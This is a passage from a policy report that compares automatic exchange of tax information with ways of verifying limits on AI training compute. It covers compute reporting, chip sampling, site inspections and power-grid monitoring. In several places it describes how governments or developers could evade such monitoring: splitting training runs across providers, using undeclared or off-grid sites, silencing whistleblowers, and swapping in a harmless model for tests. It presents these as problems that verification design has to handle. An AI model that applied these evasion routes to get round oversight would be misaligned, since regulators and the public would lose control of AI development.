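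Foster plans to go further next year with a bill that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate, verified before they could connect. A smuggled chip would then be much less valuable, whatever was written on its papers. But whoever issued the licences could also shut down lawful data centres abroad, so foreign governments would have good reason to object.

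## Automatic exchange of account information between countries

Cedar Cloud's chips are in Finland, but its customers may be anywhere. Finnish officials can inspect Cedar, but a foreign government investigating a Canadian customer has no power over the data centre. Tax authorities had the same problem for decades because they couldn't make foreign banks report on accounts held by their own residents. Since 2017, more than 100 countries have avoided this problem by sending each other bank data every year.

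### One account, two tax authorities

Suppose Ms Dahl, who lives in Copenhagen, keeps €400,000 at a bank in Luxembourg and earns €12,000 a year on it. Denmark taxes its residents on their worldwide income, so she should declare the €12,000 on her Danish return.

When she opens the account, the bank asks where she is resident for tax and checks her answer against her passport, address and other papers. After the end of each year, it sends the Luxembourg tax authority her name, address, date of birth, tax number, balance and income. Luxembourg passes the report to Denmark by the end of September. The Danish authority uses the personal details to identify her, and can then compare the €12,000 with her tax return. By then, interest she earned in January of the previous year is 20 months old.

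If a company holds the account, the bank has to classify the company as "passive" or "active". A passive company earns most of its income from investments, and the bank must report its account to the home countries of the people who control it as well as to the company's own. An active company earns most of its income from ordinary business, and the bank doesn't have to report on the people who control it. Accounts of companies listed on a stock exchange are exempt (Boas, Johannesen and colleagues, 2024, *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World*).

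### FATCA and the Common Reporting Standard

If the cook opened a savings account in Zurich, the bank would report it under an American law, the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) of 2010. FATCA requires foreign banks to identify and report on their American customers. If a bank refuses, American payers must withhold 30 percent of certain payments to it, such as dividends and interest on American securities. A bank that receives $100 million a year in such payments would lose $30 million, probably far more than it earns from customers like the cook.

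The vast majority of banks agreed to report, but secrecy laws in many countries forbade it, so the United States signed agreements with more than 100 governments. Under most of these agreements, a bank reports to its own country's tax authority, which sends the data to the IRS.

Other governments wanted the same information about their own taxpayers. In 2013 the G20 endorsed automatic exchange as a global standard. A year later the OECD published the Common Reporting Standard (CRS), which drew heavily on FATCA but left out its 30 percent charge. The first countries began exchanging data in 2017, and more, including Switzerland, followed in 2018.

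A multilateral tax convention permits countries to exchange account information, and an agreement between their tax authorities sets out what they send and when. Each country's law requires its banks to collect the data. Countries choose their exchange partners but don't have to negotiate a new treaty with each one.

All of them use the same computer format, in which every item has a fixed label. The format also includes standard messages that one authority can use to tell another that a file contains errors, according to the accounting firm KPMG (2025).

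In 2024 countries exchanged data on 171 million accounts worth almost €13 trillion, according to the OECD's *International community meets in New Delhi to reflect on latest advances* (2025). By December 2025, 116 countries and territories had started exchanging data, and 13 more had promised to start by 2028. The OECD also credits exchange of information and related measures with at least €135 billion in extra tax, interest and penalties. That total includes money from voluntary disclosure programmes and offshore investigations, some of which might have been collected without the exchanges.

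### Who checks the countries

A tax authority can fine a domestic bank that sends it bad data, but Denmark can't fine a bank in Singapore. Singapore's authority could, but it has less incentive to because the data would be used to collect another country's tax. Governments therefore review each other through the Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes. Its reviewers first examined each country's laws, then what happens in practice. In a second round, which began in 2023, they also visit the country to meet officials and banks, according to the OECD's *Peer Review of the Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information 2025 Update* (2025).

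Countries score much better on law than on practice. Of the 118 countries the reviewers had assessed by late 2025, 97 percent had all or nearly all of the necessary laws. Of the 108 whose practice they had rated, 68 were on track, 19 were partially compliant and 21 were non-compliant.

A 2023 amendment extended the standard to electronic money and central bank digital currencies, and requires banks to report whether they hold a valid statement of the customer's residence. EU law applies the amendment from January 2026, so countries should first exchange the new data in 2027.

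Under the separate Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework (CARF), exchanges and brokers report their customers' transactions. By March 2026, 76 countries and territories had committed to it, according to VATupdate's *OECD Strengthening Capacities to Advance Tax Transparency and Mobilise Domestic Resources* (2026). CryptoSlate reports that 47 of them plan to start exchanging information by 2027, 28 by 2028 and the United States by 2029. Some countries with important crypto businesses had not committed. IFC Review's *Offshore Crypto* reports that draft US rules reached the White House for review in November 2025.

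### Treaties that moved the money

Before automatic exchange, a government had to request account information from other countries. In 2009 the G20 threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties promising to provide bank information on request. But a tax authority could request information only about a particular person it had documented reasons to suspect. Between 2006 and 2010 the United States made 894 requests under more than 80 treaties. By comparison, one Swiss bank admitted to having had more than 19,000 American customers with undeclared accounts.

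*The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) used confidential data on who held deposits in 13 havens from late 2003 to mid-2011 to examine what happened when a pair of countries signed a treaty. After a French-Swiss treaty, for example, French deposits in Switzerland would fall by about 11 percent. French deposits would then rise in havens that had no treaty with France, and the total in all havens would stay about the same.

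For example, after France and Switzerland agreed to share information, the wealth manager of one of France's richest people suggested moving $160 million from two undeclared Swiss accounts to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay. None of the three had agreed to share information with France. Someone taped him, and the money went back to France after newspapers obtained the recording.

Havens could meet the 12-treaty rule without giving much away by signing treaties with each other, and almost a third of the treaties they signed in 2009 were with other havens. A complete network between 52 havens and the rest of the world would have needed around 11,000 treaties, but Johannesen and Zucman counted only about 1,000 new treaties, amendments and changes of law. They concluded that a single agreement covering everyone at once would work better than signing treaties in sequence.

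The CRS was close to that. *Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2020) tested its early effect. The paper used data from 2014 to 2017 to compare deposits in havens with deposits in other countries, where depositors had no reason to react. It found that the CRS reduced haven deposits by 11.5 percent, or about $45 billion, but that deposits in the United States, which did not join, rose by about $55 billion. This doesn't prove that the same money moved, since people keep deposits in America for many reasons. The data end before most countries had exchanged anything, so they mainly reflect how people reacted to the prospect of exchange.

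### What happened to Danish money

Boas and colleagues had much better data. They had every report that foreign banks sent to Denmark from 2016 to 2019, and could link most of them to Danish tax returns, wealth records and bank transfers.

The first evidence comes from money sent to Denmark from havens. Danes receive transfers from their own accounts there and from other people's, such as an employer's. Only transfers from their own accounts should respond to a threat to bank secrecy. The two kinds grew in parallel until 2012. After the G20's announcement in 2013, transfers from people's own accounts roughly doubled relative to the others. The whole increase came from the 5 percent or so of people who moved more than 500,000 kroner (about $80,000) in a year.

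This wealth had almost certainly been hidden, because the total wealth known to the tax authority rose one for one with the transfers. Three years later, every 100 kroner brought home added about 4 kroner a year to declared investment income, and the owners were still paying more tax.

The number of people who declared foreign investment income themselves also tripled. Most had small accounts, so this added only about half as much wealth as the money moved back from abroad.

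Auditors then examined a sample of the 3,655 people whose foreign banks had reported at least 5,000 kroner more income than they had declared. An estimated 78 percent of the whole group had underreported, but only about half of the gap between reported and declared income was real. Much of the rest came from mistakes by banks, which had reported wrong amounts, used the wrong currency, or attributed income to people who had none or didn't live in Denmark.

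Without automatic exchange, the researchers estimate, Danes would have had 27 billion kroner of undeclared wealth in their own names abroad in 2019.

| What became of that wealth | Share |
|---|---|
| Owners moved it to Denmark | 38% |
| Owners began to declare it | 22% |
| Owners still hid it, but auditors could find it from bank reports | 13% |
| Nobody in the tax authority could see it | 27% |

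The first three rows give the study's main estimate of about 70 percent, with a plausible range of 54 to 93 percent. The third row is only a possibility, because the audits still have to be done. Denmark has a well-funded tax authority, so countries with weaker ones may gain less.

Even so, cross-border reports worked much less well than domestic ones. Danes failed to declare at least 16 percent of the foreign income that banks reported, compared with 0.3 percent of income with third-party reports in the earlier Danish audits. About a quarter of foreign banks, nearly all of them small, sent only reports that Denmark could not match to anyone.

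Some banks seem to have sent no reports on some of their customers. The researchers identified 20,383 people who had moved money to or from their own foreign accounts in both 2019 and 2020, so Denmark should have received a report on each of them. Denmark could match a report to only 48 percent of them. Poor matching explains part of the shortfall, since Denmark matched only 68 percent of all reports. If matching worked equally well for this group, banks failed to report on (68 − 48)/68, or about 30 percent, of these people, and on about 17 percent of their wealth. Either the banks broke the rules or the customers found a legal way around them.

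Worldwide estimates are rougher, because governments publish little about what they exchange. The EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 24* found a large fall in offshore evasion. Untaxed wealth in havens dropped from about 9 percent of world GDP to between 3 and 4 percent, according to EUobserver's *Global 'billionaires tax' could raise €236bn, report finds*. About a quarter of offshore financial wealth was still untaxed, according to Social Europe's *Global tax evasion*.

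Total offshore wealth has not shrunk in the same way. Godar and Vergara (2026), in *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency*, put it at around 7 percent of households' financial wealth throughout 2001–2023. Both findings can be true, because Ms Dahl could keep her account in Luxembourg and start paying tax on it.

### Houses, passports and the American exception

The CRS covers financial accounts, so someone who sells their shares and buys a flat in London has nothing for a bank to report. Jeanne Bomare and Ségal Le Guern Herry found in *Avoiding Transparency through Offshore Real Estate* (2023) that investment in British property through offshore companies rose as the CRS came in. They estimated that about a quarter of the money that left havens because of the CRS went into property. Unlisted shares and precious metals are also outside the standard.

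A customer can also keep the account and misstate where they live. If Ms Dahl buys citizenship from a Caribbean island that sells it for an investment or donation, she can show a Luxembourg bank her new passport and claim to be resident on the island. The bank's report then goes to the island, which may not tax her. Dominika Langenmayr and Lennard Zyska found, in *Escaping the exchange of information* (2023), that deposits in tax havens from countries with such programmes rose after the programmes began. This evidence is indirect because the data don't show who opened the accounts. But it is hard to explain why a small country's residents would suddenly need more offshore accounts just as their government began selling passports.

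The United States is the largest gap in automatic exchange. Under its FATCA agreements it receives far more data than it gives. It sends many partners data on interest and dividends, but Boas and colleagues note that the reports Denmark receives under FATCA contain no balances. American banks also don't have to tell partner countries who owns or controls a foreign shell company. The Obama administration asked Congress for the power to collect and share more, but Congress did not grant it. The US government has little reason to change this, since the 30 percent charge brings in the data it wants without an equal exchange, and extra reporting would cost American banks money for the benefit of foreign tax offices.

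Godar and Vergara find that the management of offshore wealth is shifting from Switzerland towards Asian centres, the United Kingdom and the United States. Of these destinations, only the United States is outside the CRS, so secrecy alone can't explain the shift.

### What a compute report would contain

Governments could copy much of this for compute. The table compares the CRS with one possible design.

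| | Account report under the CRS | Compute report |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Banks, brokers, insurers and investment firms | Compute providers, and firms that use their own large data centres |
| Identity | Name, address, date of birth, tax number | Company name, standard identification number, headquarters, ultimate parent, beneficial owners |
| Amounts | Balance, interest, dividends, proceeds of sales | Chip-hours for each chip model, largest number of chips linked at once, share of hours that look like training |
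| Which country receives it | Where the holder is resident, plus the owners' countries if a company is passive | Where the customer has its headquarters and ultimate parent, and where its beneficial owners live |
| How often | Yearly | Monthly |

Suppose Elm Systems, a developer in Canada, splits a training run among three providers. It uses 3.2 million H100 chip-hours at Cedar in Finland, 2.4 million in Japan and 4 million in Brazil. At 35 percent of peak speed, this comes to about 4 × 10²⁴, 3 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. No provider or host country sees more than 10²⁵ FLOP. But all three reports go to Canada, which can add them up to get 1.2 × 10²⁵. This would provide much of what Seferis and Fist want from a central body, without requiring rival cloud companies to share customer data with each other. It would work only if each country required reports on jobs far smaller than the legal limit.

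The report should give chip-hours rather than FLOP. Danish auditors found banks confusing currencies, and providers could similarly disagree about how to count 8-bit and 16-bit operations. Canada can convert chip-hours to FLOP itself if it knows the chip model. The OECD's *Crypto‑Asset Reporting Framework XML Schema (July 2025)* (2025) also allows countries to use its data format for reports from companies to their own authority. With a similar arrangement, Cedar would have to fill in only one form.

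Some CRS rules would fail badly if governments copied them for AI. An AI company is usually an active business, so under the CRS rule Cedar would never have to look for Ms Lin behind Alder Models. Many of the biggest developers and their parents are listed companies, which the CRS leaves out. Yearly exchange is also too slow. If a 90-day run began in January 2025, Canada would learn about it under the CRS timetable about 18 months after it finished.

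Who receives the report also matters more. A company can move its registration to another country more cheaply than Ms Dahl can buy a passport, so a report sent only to the country of registration would often reach the wrong government. Sending it to several governments makes a false claim less useful, though each extra recipient adds a risk that trade secrets will leak. If one of those governments is itself behind the run, sending it a copy achieves nothing.

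Canada would also need a way to use its figure of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Denmark can compare a bank report with a tax return. EU officials could similarly compare a compute report with the notification that the AI Act requires above 10²⁵ FLOP, and ask a developer why it had not sent one. A country with no such requirement would have no developer declaration to check the report against. An exchange would therefore be most useful at first among countries that already require developers to declare large runs.

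Finland would gain little by checking Cedar's reports on a Canadian company, just as Singapore gains little by checking its banks' reports. Peer review would help, but the Danish study suggests a better test. Canada could look at which of its developers pay foreign cloud companies, and ask Finland about any that don't appear in Finland's reports. Canada would have at most a few hundred large customers to check, while Denmark received 312,074 reports on individuals' accounts for 2019 alone.

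That small number also calls for more complete reporting. Foreign banks seem to have missed 17 percent of wealth in the Danish sample. If foreign providers missed large runs at the same rate, and there were ten such runs, the chance that at least one went unreported would be about 84 percent.

### The cost of refusing

Tax havens gave up secrecy mainly because they had more to lose by keeping it. For compute, the obvious equivalent of dollar payments is access to chips. The United States and its partners could sell advanced chips only to data centres in countries that take part in the exchange. This threat is in one way stronger than FATCA's, because a bank can stay in business without American investments, but nobody outside a short supply chain that runs through TSMC can make comparable chips in quantity.

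Denying an operator new chips also works more slowly than charging it a share of its income. Suppose an operator rents out 10,000 H100s all year at $2 an hour, earning $175 million. If it refuses to report and loses access to new chips, it still earns that much in the first year, and perhaps for several years after. A 30 percent charge on its income would cost it $53 million in the first year. Governments could combine the two by making customers in member countries withhold part of what they pay to providers that don't report. The charge would not reach the operators governments should worry about most, those whose customers are all in non-member countries.

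Countries could be chosen for compute reporting much as the Global Forum chose them for tax reporting. It exempted developing countries without a financial centre from joining the CRS, according to the OECD's *Automatic exchange of information ratings*. For crypto, it identifies the "relevant" countries, asks them to commit by a set date, and watches more closely those that may soon become relevant, according to OECD slides. For compute, the relevant countries would be those with many advanced chips, which are easier to identify than the countries where crypto traders do business.

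A non-member could undermine the exchange by hosting training runs that members would otherwise have to report, as the United States attracted deposits after the CRS. But training runs are harder to move than deposits, because a data centre can't do more work than its chips allow, whereas a bank can accept a billion dollars overnight. A small country hoping to become a haven for training runs would first have to buy thousands of chips and find the electricity for them, which usually takes a year or more. Members would have time to notice and could refuse to sell it the chips.

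That protection doesn't apply to a country that already has the chips, and the United States has more than any other. If it treated compute as it treats bank accounts, it would demand reports from data centres in Finland and Malaysia and send little in return. A European developer could then train its model in Virginia, and the European Commission would have to rely on the developer to report how much compute it used. The United States could use its control over chip sales to make other countries join, so it could start such an exchange almost alone, as it did with FATCA. But other governments would have good reason to refuse a system in which the largest host of AI compute did not report.

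## When the party being checked is a state

When Luxembourg reports Ms Dahl's account to Denmark, both governments want to catch people who hide income from tax offices. Luxembourg may be slow or careless, but it is reporting on someone else's money.

Unlike tax information exchange, an agreement to limit AI training could fail because a government is itself the evader. Suppose the United States and China each promise not to train models above some size, and one of them secretly orders a larger run. The cloud company that owns the chips, the utility that reads the meter and the engineers who run the job are all subject to that country's laws, and its government can order them to keep quiet.

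### The argument that tax lessons fail

The argument has four premises:

1. A reporting system works only if someone the checked party doesn't control keeps a record of the activity.
2. Under an AI agreement, the party that cheats may be a government.
3. A government controls the firms, utilities and employees that would keep the records.
4. No higher authority can audit a government or fine it.

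If all four are true, tax reporting seems to have nothing to teach about checking a government.

An AI agreement would bind private companies as well as governments, and either might cheat. A government that has accepted a limit for its own reasons must enforce it against developers who could earn billions by breaking it. It is then in the same position as the IRS, and it needs reports from compute providers, checks on who owns their customers, and a register of chips. In the harder cases, between state and private cheating, a government doesn't order a prohibited training run but avoids finding out about one, as tax havens did with foreigners' undeclared deposits.

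Governments control the record keepers inside their own borders, but not those abroad. Some publish misleading trade figures, which foreigners can detect by checking other records. Chinese customs has reported almost no crude oil from Iran since 2022, although companies that track tankers counted more than a million barrels a day arriving. Its figures for 2024 also showed more than twice as much crude from Malaysia as Malaysia produces, so much of that oil must have come from elsewhere. For AI chips, the best foreign record is in Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the advanced ones. That record is less useful for checking China, which also makes AI chips in its own factories.

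Outsiders can audit a government only to a limited extent. The Global Forum's peer reviewers have rated 21 countries non-compliant in practice, but they assess how well a country supervises its banks, and they need the country's help to do it. Nuclear inspections are a closer precedent. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) analysed samples from the plant and concluded that North Korea had done so several times. When the agency asked to inspect two more sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Physical evidence exposed the false declaration within about a year, but it did not stop the programme, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

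Nobody can fine a state, but the other parties can respond by leaving the agreement, imposing sanctions or speeding up their own AI development. As with tax, a 50 percent chance of detection is enough to deter a secret run if exposure would wipe out the state's gain and impose a further loss of the same size. But the gain could be enormous. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that if a large enough lead in AI brought a lasting advantage, the leading country would have little reason to accept monitoring.

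The argument shows that a state's own cloud companies are no longer third parties when the state is the suspect, so independent records have to come from abroad or from inspectors whom the state lets in. It can't show that lessons from tax collection are useless, because its premise about independent records is itself such a lesson.

### What states would declare, and to whom

Baker and colleagues, like Scher and Thiergart, design their systems to work even when a state is determined to cheat. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes further and includes the full text of a draft treaty. Like Scher and Thiergart's work, it comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief is shorter, and its reporting model suits private developers who rent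 compute.

| Proposal | What the state or developer declares | Who checks | What does not exist yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | The models, data and code behind any use of thousands of chips for months | Devices that both sides have vetted, plus interviewers, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies | Purpose-built taps and sensors, tamper-proof server cases, small clusters that both sides trust |
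| Scher and Thiergart | Where the chips are and what they did | Inspectors with access to data centres | Secure processors attached to chips, data centres that both sides trust |
| Scher and colleagues | Groups of more than 16 H100s or the equivalent, and training runs above 10²² FLOP | A technical body under a US–Chinese council, and each country's own intelligence services | A full list of existing chips, tamper-resistant monitoring inside chips, the political will |
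| UN Scientific Advisory Board | Plans to train a highly capable model | The compute provider, before it grants access | The international notification system, and hardware checks that rival states would trust |

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle confirm compliance on its own. Three use devices: security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors that measure things like power draw. For example, if a developer declares that a cluster was answering users' questions, a tap should detect the traffic such work produces. The other three layers rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

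If each of the six layers had a 50 percent chance of exposing a violation and they failed independently, all six would miss it only once in 64 times. But a state can make several fail together. Frightened employees will not call a hotline or speak honestly in an interview. An unknown data centre has no taps or sensors, and if nobody tracked its chips from the factory, nobody receives reports from their security features. Intelligence services may then be the only layer left, and the chance of detection falls to 50 percent.

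The layers that rely on people need little new technology. Baker and colleagues expect that a state could get around the devices until researchers make substantial progress on many problems. They also warn that verification without safeguards could leak secrets and concentrate power.

Scher and Thiergart organise their proposal around three goals: finding the chips, showing that known chips are not doing a large training run, and showing that a test of a model was authentic. Inspectors could start on the first goal immediately by counting the chips in each data centre and installing cameras to make sure none leave.

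For the second goal, one of their more promising ideas is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Each group of, say, 128 chips would have fast links inside it and a very slow link to the outside. A group writing 100,000 words a second for users would send out less than a megabyte a second. Training a model with 400 billion parameters across groups would require sharing updates of about 800 gigabytes, each of which would take nine days to send at one megabyte a second. Training methods that share updates rarely or compress them would weaken this limit, so inspectors would have to keep reviewing it.

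The third goal matters if countries agree to test each other's models. A country could submit a harmless model for testing and use a different one. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test inside a secure area of the chip that accepts only code both sides have approved, and checking that the model there is the same one the country uses. They doubt that current chips are secure against a well-funded state. Most of their mechanisms need years of research, though Scher and Thiergart argue that giving inspectors physical access can often make up for missing technology.

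The MIRI draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's notification threshold. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent computing power in other chips, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 35 percent of their peak speed, they would take three weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and almost six years to reach 10²⁴, which explains why the treaty can leave such small groups of chips unmonitored.

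The draft also restricts research that could lead to superintelligence, because better algorithms would make models more capable even without more compute. This is probably its hardest part to verify, because researchers' ideas can't be counted the way chips can. The treaty would therefore rely on interviews and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would give up some useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, and inspections might leak sensitive information. They think the treaty is worth these drawbacks because they consider the risk of human extinction from superintelligence unacceptable. A government that thinks this risk is much lower would have little reason to sign.

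The UN board's proposed reporting system is the closest to tax reporting. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the compute provider would confirm the notification before granting access. The board considers this technically feasible and leaves the politics aside. The system would work well against a private company trying to avoid its government's rules. But if the government is training the model, it may receive the notification itself and can tell the provider what to confirm.

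For checks between rival states, the board suggests hardware that could attest to what a chip has done without revealing secrets. Some experts estimate that getting this hardware ready for production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others think it is impossible. The board also suggests neutral data centres that rival countries would build and guard together.

In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a blogger who says he is not an expert, thinks that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and checking with inspectors and satellites. He expects that better verification technology would let the data centres reopen for permitted work. That fits what the researchers say about their devices.

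### Sampling the chips

Inspectors don't have to examine every chip, because one chip from a forbidden training run is enough to expose the run. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that software built into each chip occasionally save a fingerprint of the part of the model in the chip's memory, and that the developer keep a record of how it trained each model. Inspectors would choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering, and ask the developer to show which training run produced each fingerprint.

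The number of chips to inspect per year, n, depends on p, the chance of detection the inspectors want, and q, the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence:

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s, and the limit is just under 10²⁵ FLOP. A run of that size over a year takes at least 314 H100s working at full speed, or 0.314 percent of the stock. If each chip saves a fingerprint about every ten days, and inspectors check the last 30 days, a chip used in the run has a 95 percent chance of holding at least one. The chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of the run, q, is therefore about 0.3 percent. For a 90 percent chance of detection, inspectors need to examine 771 chips a year, less than 1 percent of the total.

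The full-speed assumption favours the cheater. At 35 percent of peak speed, the run would occupy about 900 chips, and about 270 inspections would be enough. But the method guarantees detection at this rate only for runs of at least twice the limit. A fingerprint from the first half of such a run does not prove a violation, because the developer could still have stopped before exceeding the limit.

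A government could tell ten companies to contribute chips to the same run, making each company's share much smaller. Shavit proposes treating all the world's chips as one stock and sampling from it. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, the job needs 232 inspectors, compared with the roughly 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The number of inspectors needed grows in proportion to the number of chips.

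Chip makers would still have to build the fingerprinting software, and Shavit notes that many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. Inspectors also need a reliable way to check a training record without seeing the developer's data or model, which is an unsolved research problem. The method also samples only the chips that inspectors know about.

### Sampling the sites

Until such chips exist, inspectors would have to visit data centres. Suppose a country declares 200 sites, four of them are breaking the agreement, and inspectors visit 40 at random. A visit always reveals a breach. The chance that all 40 visits miss is

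(160/200) × (159/199) × (158/198) × (157/197) ≈ 0.41,

so the chance of catching at least one is about 59 percent. If the inspectors draw a new sample the next year and the four sites are still in breach, the chance of catching at least one in the two years is about 83 percent. To reach 90 percent in a single year, they would have to visit 87 sites.

If the breach is at a 201st site that the country never declared, inspectors could visit all 200 declared sites and find nothing wrong. If they think a cheater is equally likely to use a declared site or a hidden one, their 40 visits have only about a 30 percent chance of catching the cheater, and even 200 visits would have a 50 percent chance. Past a certain point, money is better spent on finding undeclared sites than on more visits to declared ones.

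The number of inspections is also a political question. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The ban needed inspections because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Daley notes that neither number came from a technical expert. Each reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept and how much spying it feared. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

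Daley expects the same dispute to be worse over AI, because improving one part of verification can damage another. Closer inspection gives more assurance but reveals more secrets. If inspectors agree to see less, they are less certain, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that uncertainty to demand more inspections. Better AI analysis also lets inspectors infer more from what they see. Shavit's partial solution is to take the sampled chips to a neutral place so that foreign inspectors never enter the data centre.

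### Finding what nobody declared

Just as tax auditors compare a taxpayer's house with her declared income, inspectors could look for undeclared compute by comparing what a country declares with evidence it can't easily change.

Chip production totals are the nearest equivalent of the house. Suppose factory records show that a country has received 3 million AI chips. It declares 2.9 million in use and shows the inspectors 60,000 broken ones. The 40,000 unaccounted for are 1.3 percent of the total, far less than the American tax gap. But 40,000 H100s could do about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at 35 percent of peak speed, eleven times the EU threshold. A count accurate enough for a tax office could therefore miss a very large run. Scher and Thiergart still prefer counting chips to searching for data centres, partly because several sites can work together as one and partly because so few companies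 make chips.

Satellites are useful for checking a suspect state because the state doesn't own them. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) cites research that found a facility drawing more than about 10 megawatts is readily detectable from space. That is roughly the power 6,000 H100s use with cooling. Inspectors could compare satellite images with the list of declared sites and ask about any building that isn't on it. The images would not show whether the chips inside are training a model, and Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to their six layers because the images are less reliable.

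Whistleblowers have exposed secret facilities. In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed an undeclared nuclear site at Natanz, and IAEA inspectors visited it the following February. But governments can punish informants far more severely than companies can. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who told a British newspaper about Israel's nuclear weapons in 1986, spent 18 years in prison after Israeli agents abducted him. If fear cut the chance of disclosure to 0.01 percent per person, there would be only about a 3 percent chance that any of 300 insiders would reveal a secret run. An agreement could raise those odds by guaranteeing informants and their families asylum abroad. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, while Baker and colleagues are less sure because so much depends on staff loyalty.

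Electricity use is harder to hide than what an employee knows. Parshall, of the Canary Institute, studied how well American power grid data could reveal undeclared chips. The smallest group in the study was 16 H100s, the most that the MIRI draft would allow outside monitored sites. With cooling, such a group draws about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 average American households and too much to pass for an ordinary home.

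A group of chips with its own electricity meter also stands out among businesses, because most businesses use much less power at night, while chips that are training a model run around the clock. Of 796 measured buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had nearly constant demand, with average use above 90 percent of the peak in a typical month. A utility could list such customers and send an inspector to each one.

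Utilities already do this for other purposes. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Parshall estimates that each site used about as much power as 16 H100s. The utility compared the power it sent down its lines with the power its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

Parshall also calculated how many random inspections it would take to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one site of a secret training network within two years. In the least favourable case for inspectors, it would take about 40,000 a year for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, 7,000 for 10²⁶ and 800 for 10²⁷. Larger runs are easier to find because they need more chips in more places. American workplace safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year, so enough inspections to find all but the smallest of these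 runs seem feasible. The calculation assumes that an inspector who visits the right building always finds the chips, and it leaves out sites that generate their own power off the grid.

These results apply to a government that trusts its own meters and wants to find private violators. They would not help the United States and China check each other. In most of China, for example, a state-owned company runs the grid. A rival could ask to install its own sealed meters at substations, but those meters would also show when weapons factories and military bases were busy, so most governments would refuse.

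### What governments have agreed

In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Both governments published short statements. The American one calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it, but the passages quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) contain nearly identical commitments, and neither mentions verification.

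Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two sides also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Common testing methods would help any later agreement, because a country can't check a rival's test results if the two disagree about how to run the test. At the Shenzhen meeting, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

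In September, twenty countries, including Germany and Canada but not the United States, called for a global body to oversee AI (Hallas, 2026, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*). The UN Security Council discussed AI two days later. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that AI arms control, like nuclear disarmament, will fail without ways to check commitments.

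The incident channel relies on self-reporting. Each government decides whether something has gone wrong with its country's models and whether to tell the other, which has no separate record to check the report against. Public statements in mid-November did not say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Still, such channels can come well before inspections. Washington and Moscow set up their nuclear hotline in 1963 and first agreed to on-site inspections of each other's nuclear missiles in 1987.

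Daley describes a possible next step in which each country would declare any training run above an agreed size before starting it, and a jointly governed office would compare records of chip use with chip inventories. The agreement would not cap the size of runs, so a government that fears falling behind could accept it more easily. Each side would have warning of the other's largest projects, but only if the office had an accurate count of the chips in both countries and could visit a data centre when the records and inventories didn't match.

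## Whether authorities use, protect and keep the data

An office like the one Daley describes, which would compare two countries' records of chip use, could receive accurate records and still fail. Its staff might not act on a mismatch, someone might steal the records, or a later government might stop sending them. Tax authorities have had all of these problems.

### What the IRS did with foreign bank reports

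FATCA requires foreign banks to report their American customers' accounts, and it requires those customers to list their larger foreign accounts with their tax returns. The IRS can compare the two to look for people who left out an account that a bank reported. The penalty for leaving one out starts at $10,000 and can reach $60,000.

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, found in 2018 that the IRS had spent nearly $380 million on FATCA. It also found that matching had failed because the banks' reports had missing or invalid taxpayer numbers. In 2022 TIGTA estimated that more than 330,000 people might not have filed the form. According to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS FATCA enforcement fell short, TIGTA says*, the IRS could have charged them $3.3 billion but had charged about $14 million.

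TIGTA's *The IRS Has Not Successfully Addressed the Highest Balance Foreign Account Tax* (2026) examines an IRS campaign that identified 1,609 people with very large foreign balances and no matching form. Staff removed 447 because of bad data and 757 because they had reported the account on a different form, leaving 405 who seemed to have broken the law.

| What the IRS did | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
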